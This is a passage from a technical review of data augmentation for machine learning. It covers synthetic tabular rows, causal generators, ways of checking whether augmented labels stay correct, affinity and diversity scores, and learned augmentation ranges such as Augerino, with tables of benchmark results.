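| Dataset | Original rows | CRB | Teshima and Sugiyama | TabDDPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
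| Causal Chamber | 0.422 | 0.383 | 0.474 | 0.483 |
| White wine | 0.679 | 0.689 | 0.874 | 0.757 |
| Red wine | 0.587 | 0.635 | 0.831 | 0.586 |
| Boston Housing | 0.364 | 0.457 | 1.886 | 0.371 |
| Proteins in cells (Sachs) | 0.998 | 0.766 | 0.596 | 0.545 |

This design tests whether generated rows can replace real ones, not whether adding them helps. On Boston Housing, CRB's rows were clearly worse than the originals, but adding them to the originals might still have done no harm. The Chamber result is more impressive under this design, because the generated rows were more useful than the real rows they came from. The Chamber also meets CRB's assumptions unusually well because it has no hidden confounders, a condition nobody can guarantee for house prices.

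The protein result is odd because all the methods appear to improve greatly on the original 100 rows, although they learned from those same rows. An error of 0.998 is also about what guessing the average would give if the data were scaled in the same way. The apparent improvement may have more to do with how the baseline was trained than with augmentation.

### Fine-tuning a model that has already seen many tables

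Tabular foundation models are networks trained on a very large number of tables so they can make predictions for a new table with little or no further training. Fine-tuning continues the training on the new table, but easily overfits when that table is small. Bühler, Purucker and Hutter (2026), in *Causal Data Augmentation for Robust Fine-Tuning of Tabular Foundation Models*, tried to prevent this with causally generated rows.

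They learned a graph from each dataset, fitted a structural causal model to it, and fine-tuned the model Mitra on equal parts real and generated rows. The test covered 33 classification datasets, with at most 600 rows for training and 200 for deciding when to stop. Comparing the methods took 2,310 fine-tuning runs.

The median gain in AUC over the original Mitra was 0.12% with the causal rows and 0.10% with ordinary fine-tuning. These gains would raise an AUC of 0.8000 to 0.8010 and 0.8008, respectively. Fine-tuning on causal rows alone produced a negative median gain.

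The mixture made the results steadier, which is a better argument for it. The standard deviation of the gains across datasets fell from 0.98 to 0.63 percentage points. Ordinary fine-tuning also looked better on the 200 validation rows than on the test rows, by a median of 0.67 points, and the mixture reduced this gap to 0.30.

It isn't clear that the causal graph was responsible. Mixing real rows with rows from a generator that used no graph gave a median gain of 0.10% and a narrow spread. Some of the stability may come from mixing in rows from any reasonable generator.

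### Plausible rows and useful rows

Developers usually train a generator to produce rows that look real. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is the wrong target for augmentation. They define the utility of a set of new rows S, added to training data D, as the resulting fall in the model's loss on real held-out rows:

utility = loss after training on D − loss after training on D and S

A generator that imitates the data well mostly produces typical rows, which the model may already handle correctly. Such rows add little, even though they are plausible. This resembles the earlier finding for images that correctly labelled copies could still make a model worse.

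They tested this on seven datasets, with between 20 and 500 real rows and 500 generated ones. The table shows classification accuracy with 50 real rows, averaged over six kinds of classifier:

| Dataset | Real rows only | SMOTE | CTGAN | TabDiff | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse proteins | 59.4% | 59.4% | 49.5% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| Credit risk | 65.3% | 67.2% | 60.4% | 67.6% | 69.7% |
| Electricity | 69.1% | 64.7% | 63.6% | 68.1% | 71.6% |
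| Fourier | 59.0% | 60.7% | 43.7% | 46.2% | 62.9% |
| Steel | 78.6% | 84.4% | 72.9% | 87.8% | 94.3% |

CTGAN lowered accuracy on all five datasets, and TabDiff, a more recent diffusion model, lowered it on three. TAP, the paper's own method, uses TabDiff as its generator, so the same generator could help or hurt depending on how a method used it.

TAP keeps a real row's label and some of its columns, and the generator fills in the rest. TAP rejects rows with impossible values and collects the others in a pool. It adds the pool to the training data only if a fast model estimates that this will lower the loss on real rows. In tests with 20 to 100 real rows, training with TAP gave better results than training on real data alone in every run. Without the check for invalid rows, it did so in only 57% of runs.

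In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues sorted generated rows into five groups by how well each row's label agreed with a trained model's prediction, then added one group at a time to the training data. The middle groups helped most. The group with the worst agreement, where wrong labels are most likely, did harm. The group with the best agreement helped less than the middle groups, presumably because the model had little left to learn from it.

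In *Below what training size do deep tabular generators stop beating trivial baselines?*, Shrivastava (2026) compared three deep generators (CTGAN, TVAE and TabDDPM) with four simple methods, including two forms of SMOTE, over 2,220 runs. Shrivastava preregistered the main measure, the analyses and the results that would count against the predictions. The benchmark used eight large datasets, cut down to between 200 and 20,000 rows, and four clinical datasets that were already small. The study trained classifiers on the generated rows alone and tested them on real ones.

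Across eight large datasets and three deep generators, 23 of the 24 pairs showed no size at which the deep generator beat the best simple method by more than the variation between random seeds. The best simple method beat every deep generator in 62% of comparisons at the three smallest sizes, and in all comparisons at 2,000 rows or more. This contradicted Shrivastava's expectation that the simple methods' advantage would be largest with the least data.

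"Simple" here refers mostly to SMOTE. Another simple method draws each column separately, including the label, which amounts to swapping every cell between rows at random. On a census dataset with 5,000 rows, classifiers trained on its output had an AUC of 0.49, no better than chance, compared with 0.90 for SMOTE and 0.91 for real rows.

The benchmark also supports the distinction between plausible and useful rows. TabDDPM's rows were the hardest to tell from real ones, but SMOTE's were usually better for training. A classifier trained to spot generated rows had an average AUC of 0.81 on TabDDPM's rows and 0.94 on SMOTE's. SMOTE protects privacy less well, however, because its rows stay close to real patients. An attack designed to detect whether a particular record was in the training data had an AUC of 0.74 against SMOTE and 0.57 against TabDDPM.

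The classifiers were never trained on real and generated rows together, so these results don't show that SMOTE is a good way to enlarge a dataset. When Zhang and colleagues did combine them, SMOTE raised accuracy by almost six points on the steel data and lowered it by more than four on the electricity data. In Shrivastava's benchmark, the best method was also often uncertain, because the gap between the top two was smaller than the variation between seeds in 81% of comparisons.

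SMOTE's lead was less consistent on the four naturally small clinical datasets. TabDDPM came first on one, TVAE on another, and TVAE tied with a form of SMOTE on a third. Results on large datasets cut down to 200 rows may therefore be a poor guide to results on data from a clinic with only 200 patients.

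## How far the assumption can be checked

A model can improve with augmentation even when some of the added labels are wrong, so better accuracy doesn't confirm the assumption. Someone has to examine the altered examples. Suppose a filter darkens retinal photographs to imitate switching off the room light. "Diseased" may no longer be the right label for the darkened picture, and the filter may also have changed something besides the lighting, such as how clearly the vessels show. Even a perfect filter would leave other false cues in place, such as a difference between the two districts' cameras.

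No single check covers all three problems:

| Check | Is the label still correct? | Did only nuisance factors change? | Are all the relevant ones covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People relabel altered examples | Yes, if the label describes what the input shows | Only if the damage is enough to change the label | No |
| A model relabels them | Partly, since the model makes mistakes too | No | No |
| Compare the edit with a real second photograph | Partly | Yes, for that factor | No |
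| See whether a classifier can still name the domain | No | No | Partly |
| Test an independence that the causal graph implies | No | No | It can reveal a gap but can't rule one out |

### Asking people again

Suppose people relabel n altered examples, drawn at random, and find no changed labels. If the true rate of change is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

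p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 300 clean checks, the rate is therefore below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

This is an average over all the data. A class that makes up 1% of the data contributes only about three of the 300 examples, and three clean checks are compatible with a rate of up to 63% in that class. If the edit broke half of that class's labels, the overall rate would be 0.5%, and a random sample of 300 would include none of the broken labels 22% of the time.

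Sampling a fixed number from each class avoids this, but it takes more work. Finding no wrong labels in 30 checks puts a class's rate below about 10%, so 100 classes need 3,000 checks. Showing that every class is below 1% takes 30,000. It makes sense to start with classes that the edit might turn into one another, such as 6s and 9s, and with any whose accuracy fell after augmentation.

Random checks also include few of the strongest transformations. If a program rotates pictures by a random angle of up to 60 degrees, only about 50 of 300 checks will involve more than 50 degrees. Checking all 300 at the full 60 degrees is usually more informative. If labels only become less reliable as the angle grows, a clean result at 60 degrees also applies to every smaller angle. Labels don't always follow that pattern, since an 8 looks like an infinity sign at 90 degrees and like an 8 again at 180.

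The calculation also assumes that people never make mistakes. In the test of children's mindreading, annotators agreed on 94% of unedited answers. At that rate, 300 checks would turn up about 18 apparent changes even if no labels had changed. A fairer test mixes in unedited examples, without telling the annotators which they are, and compares the two rates of disagreement. But with 300 of each, the difference is uncertain by about 4 percentage points either way, so the test could not detect a 1% rate of label change.

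### Speeding up the search

Reading altered texts one at a time is slow. *Human-in-the-Loop Synthetic Text Data Inspection with Provenance Tracking* (Kang, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2024) presents INSPECTOR, a tool that lets users approve a whole group of texts at once. It groups texts by the transformation that produced them, or by linguistic features of the original, such as a negation. Next to each text it shows scores for grammar, fluency and how well the label fits, plus the label that GPT-3.5 predicts.

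Fifteen students each used INSPECTOR on one dataset and a plain version without these aids on another, with at most 20 minutes for each. The texts came from 20 transformations, including typos, synonyms and deleted words. One of the researchers labelled the texts to provide an answer key:

| | Film reviews, plain tool | Film reviews, INSPECTOR | Tweets, plain tool | Tweets, INSPECTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
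| Texts identified as correctly labelled | 82 | 277 | 63 | 259 |
| Accuracy of the students' judgements | 88.0% | 85.3% | 89.1% | 90.0% |

The students found three to four times as many usable texts, and the differences in accuracy weren't statistically significant. That is useful for cleaning a training set. When Kang and colleagues trained classifiers of hateful tweets on the approved texts, attacks that altered a few words succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 50% for classifiers trained on randomly chosen texts. For film reviews, the success rates were nearly equal, at 59% and 61%. But because 10% to 15% of judgements are wrong, the tool can't show that a transformation changes fewer than 1% of labels.

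Eleven of the students approved texts in groups, and on average the students rated grouping by transformation the most useful aid. Approving a whole group is risky when a transformation keeps the label correct in most texts but makes it wrong in a few, as deletion does when it removes "not". Grouping the original texts that contain a negation would reveal these errors, but the students rated grouping by linguistic features the least useful aid, at 1.9 out of 7.

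### Asking a model instead

A language model can relabel thousands of texts cheaply. In *Transplant Then Regenerate*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used one this way to check their own augmentation method. In that method, a language model writes one sentence to go before a text and another to go after it, then writes a new text to fit between them. In one example, "How big is our galaxy in diameter?" became a question about the number of stars in the Milky Way, which has different content but still fits the label "numeric".

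They then asked a language model to label the new texts and counted how often it chose the original label:

| Texts | Film reviews | Types of question | Spoken requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched originals | 95.0% | 67.5% | 95.4% |
| Other real examples | 93.6% | 70.4% | 93.3% |
| EDA (random word edits) | 92.8% | 61.9% | 91.0% |
| Back-translation | 89.8% | 63.3% | 91.2% |
| Their method | 96.9% | 71.5% | 93.5% |

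Wang and colleagues conclude that their method preserves labels well. But the model's output differed from the dataset's label on a third of the unmodified questions, so a score of 71.5% is weak evidence of whether the new questions have the right labels.

One can try to correct for the checker's mistakes. Suppose it is right about 95% of film reviews, altered or not, and the edit reverses a share r of the labels. The checker then agrees with the old label in a share

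0.95(1 − r) + 0.05r

of cases. For EDA, agreement of 92.8% gives r ≈ 2.5%. For the rewritten reviews, 96.9% gives r ≈ −2%, which is impossible. Unless this is chance, the checker is more accurate on the rewritten reviews than on real ones, perhaps because language models write reviews whose sentiment is easy for a language model to recognise. High agreement may then mean that the new texts are easy, not that the method kept more of the labels.

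The problem is worse if the checker relies on a false cue. In the earlier example, 90% of the photographed cows stand on grass. If a program changes the backgrounds so that half the cows stand on grass and half on sand, a checker that classifies only by background will reject the label "cow" on every copy with sand. Once those copies are discarded, all the remaining cows stand on grass, compared with 90% in the original photographs and 50% without the checker. The check therefore makes the augmentation strengthen the false cue it would otherwise remove. The same checker would also accept a picture in which a camel had replaced the cow, as long as the grass was still there.

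A second model helps only if it doesn't share the first model's weakness, and two models trained on similar photographs may well share it. One can first test the second model on human-labelled examples where relying on the suspected cue would give the wrong label, such as real photographs of cows on sand. This test is possible only if someone already suspects the cue.

### Affinity and diversity

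Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues (2020), in *Affinity and Diversity*, proposed two scores for an augmentation. To compute the first, they train a model on unaltered pictures and test it on held-out pictures with and without the augmentation:

affinity = accuracy on altered pictures − accuracy on unaltered pictures

diversity = final training loss of a model trained with the augmentation

They measured affinity and diversity for 204 augmentations on CIFAR-10 and 223 on ImageNet. Neither score predicted accuracy by itself. Among augmentations with similar affinity, the more diverse ones generally worked better, and among those with similar diversity, the ones with higher affinity generally did. High affinity and high diversity conflict to some extent, according to *DivAug* (2021), which looks for augmentations that maximise a different measure of diversity.

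*A Comprehensive Survey on Data Augmentation* (2024) notes that affinity is also called "correctness" or "validity", and defines it as a ratio instead of a difference. Those names are misleading because affinity doesn't measure whether a transformation preserves the label. Rotating half the pictures by 45 degrees had an affinity below −15 percentage points, yet it raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by more than 2 points. The rotation didn't change what the pictures showed, but affinity was low because the model had learned from upright ones. Replacing a cow with a camel on the same grass does change the correct label, but could have excellent affinity if the model relies on the grass. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues themselves warn that affinity depends on the model's biases and that augmentation may amplify those biases.

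High diversity can also be a bad sign, since wrong labels make training data harder to fit. They note that choosing augmentations only to raise the training loss would lead to ones that erase everything in the picture. Measuring diversity also takes a full training run, after which one could measure test accuracy directly.

An augmentation can help or hurt accuracy even when its labels stay the same. Turning every picture upside down lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by almost 50 points, but doing so only for the first third of training gave higher final accuracy than ordinary training.

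### Letting the training data choose

Some methods try to learn transformations instead of checking ones that a person chose. The simplest approach, adjusting the largest angle of rotation to minimize training loss, doesn't work. If labels survive rotations of up to 45 degrees, a sufficiently flexible model can fit the training data equally well with a limit of 0, 20 or 45 degrees. A less flexible model will usually fit best at 0, because there is less to learn without rotations. In an experiment in *Deep invariant networks with differentiable augmentation layers* (Rommel, Moreau and Gramfort, 2022), the learned angle shrank to zero.

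Most automatic methods therefore use held-out data. Let T be a set of augmentation rules and f_T the model that results from training with them:

minimise over T:  loss of f_T on held-out data

Searching for augmentations by held-out performance replaces a person's judgement about labels with the assumption that the held-out data resemble the data the model will meet in use. If the training and held-out photographs both show cows on grass, the search would not favour an augmentation that changes the background.

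Benton and colleagues avoid held-out data by adding a reward for wide ranges. In their method, Augerino, θ lists the range of each operation, such as the largest angle, and training adjusts θ together with the model:

minimise over f and θ:  (1/n) Σᵢ 𝔼ₜ[ ℓ( f(t(xᵢ)), yᵢ ) ] − λ‖θ‖²,  with t drawn from the ranges θ

Even a small λ makes the range grow as long as widening it does not increase the training loss. On the pictures of two video-game characters, the range settled at the correct limit of about 45 degrees in either direction, whether it started too narrow or too wide. On the faces whose label is the angle of rotation, it shrank to 0.003 radians, less than a fifth of a degree.

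Augerino assumes that the right range is the widest one consistent with the training labels. But the loss rises only when copies with different labels start to look alike. With the video-game characters, that happens beyond 45 degrees, when copies of upright and upside-down pictures begin to overlap. If a set of digits contained 6s but no 9s, the loss would not stop Augerino from learning half-turns. A person also has to supply the family of operations. Each range applies to every input, and *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs* (2021) addresses this limitation by learning a separate distribution for each class.

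A network can also increase the reward while barely changing the pictures. The network that Rommel and colleagues designed learns the weight and strength of each operation. With Augerino's reward, it gave most of the weight to a sideways shift of almost zero and increased the strength of operations that had hardly any weight. Rewarding weight times strength fixed the problem.

Hounie, Chamon and Ribeiro (2022), in *Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning*, turn the augmented loss into a limit:

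minimise over f:  𝔼[ ℓ( f(x), y ) ]  subject to  𝔼[ maxₜ ℓ( f(t(x)), y ) ] ≤ ε

In practice, the program samples transformations, favouring those with a high loss, instead of finding the worst one. It raises the weight on the altered copies while their loss exceeds ε and lowers it otherwise. A person still supplies the set of transformations, and cross-validation guides the choice of ε.

The constraint uses the original label y, so the method still assumes that every transformation in the set preserves the label. Hounie and colleagues consider such a set easy to specify. Their wider set includes rotations of up to 135 degrees. On CIFAR-100, the method reached 84.9% accuracy, against 84.3% for TrivialAug, but on photographs of house numbers, where rotation can make a 6 look like a 9, it scored 98.0% against 98.1%. If the weight on the altered copies stays high, the constraint is hard to satisfy.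 The cause could be wrong labels or correctly labelled pictures that are difficult to classify.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Auto-Augment with Label Preservation*, need no list of transformations. For each x, they search for an altered input x′ by solving

maximise over x′:  ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖  subject to  log p(y | x′) ≥ log p(y | x) − σ

Here φ is the model's internal representation of the input and p is its predicted probability. The search makes the representation of x′ as different as possible from that of the original input without lowering the probability of the old label by much. With σ = 0.1, a probability of 0.90 may fall as low as 0.81.

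On TissueMNIST, a set of small medical images, a standard mix of random operations lowered accuracy from 68.3% to 62.0%, while this method raised it slightly, to 68.6%. But the method uses the model being trained to judge whether the label has survived, so the check is again circular. If the model recognises cows by the grass around them, the search can change the cow itself and still pass the check.

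### Two models, one dataset

Yang and colleagues rely on an earlier lemma that for any discrete label Y, there is a nuisance variable N, independent of Y, such that Y and N together determine the input X. This is true, but it doesn't identify the real causes. For example, the room light in the clinics is correlated with disease, so it can't be N.

More generally, very different causal models can produce exactly the same data. Let Y be 1 if a patient is ill, let Z be 1 if the room light is on, and reduce the photograph to a single value X, which is 1 if it shows a dark spot. A noise variable N, independent of Y and Z, takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 with equal probability. Here are two possible models:

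- **Model A:** X = 1 − Y if N = 1. Otherwise X = Y.
- **Model B:** X = 1 − Y if N = 1 and the light is off, or if N = 2 and the light is on. Otherwise X = Y.

In both models, the photograph is misleading for a quarter of ill patients and a quarter of healthy patients, whether the room is lit or dark. The joint distribution of X, Y and Z is therefore the same in both models, so no test on these three variables can distinguish them, however much data there is.

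The predictor that answers "ill" whenever there is a spot is right 75% of the time in both models. Given the disease, its output is independent of the light, so it also passes the independence test for anti-causal problems. In Model A, switching the light never changes a patient's photograph, so the predictor is counterfactually invariant. In Model B, switching the light changes the photograph of every patient with N = 1 or N = 2, and half of the predictions would flip.

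The two models also call for different augmentations. Suppose an ill patient's photograph, taken with the light off, shows a spot. Under Model A, the lights-on copy should be the same. Under Model B, N could be 2, 3 or 4, so the spot should disappear in one in three copies.

Switching the light at random doesn't help here, because both models still predict that 25% of the photographs in each condition will be misleading. Interventions help when the rival explanations predict different averages. If lit photographs had more spots, the cause could be either the light or an old camera in one district, and switching the light at random would show which it was.

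Photographing each patient with the light on and then off can distinguish Model A from Model B. If N stays the same between the two pictures, no pairs differ under Model A and half differ under Model B. If N changes, because the patient blinks or dust moves on the lens, the pairs are less useful for distinguishing the models. When N is entirely new in each picture, 37.5% of pairs differ under both models. Taking some pairs under the same light would help by showing how much else changes.

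Data from another domain may also separate Model A from Model B. Suppose a second clinic follows the same equations, but N = 1 for 40% of its patients and each other value for 20%. Under Model A, 40% of its photographs are misleading whether the light is on or off. Under Model B, 40% are misleading with the light off and 20% with it on. Data from a clinic that differed from the first only in the balance between N = 3 and N = 4 would not separate the models.

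Montagna and Locatello's theorem, which recovers counterfactuals from three sufficiently different settings, doesn't cover this example, because X, Y and Z don't always reveal N. Their experiments tested putting variables in causal order, which is easier than recovering counterfactuals. On a scale where 0 is perfect, the average error was about 0.1 with three variables and 0.3 with twenty, while methods designed for a single dataset did no better than a random order. Montagna and Locatello advise care in assuming that there are no causal loops or hidden common causes, because inferring counterfactuals from observed data depends heavily on both assumptions.
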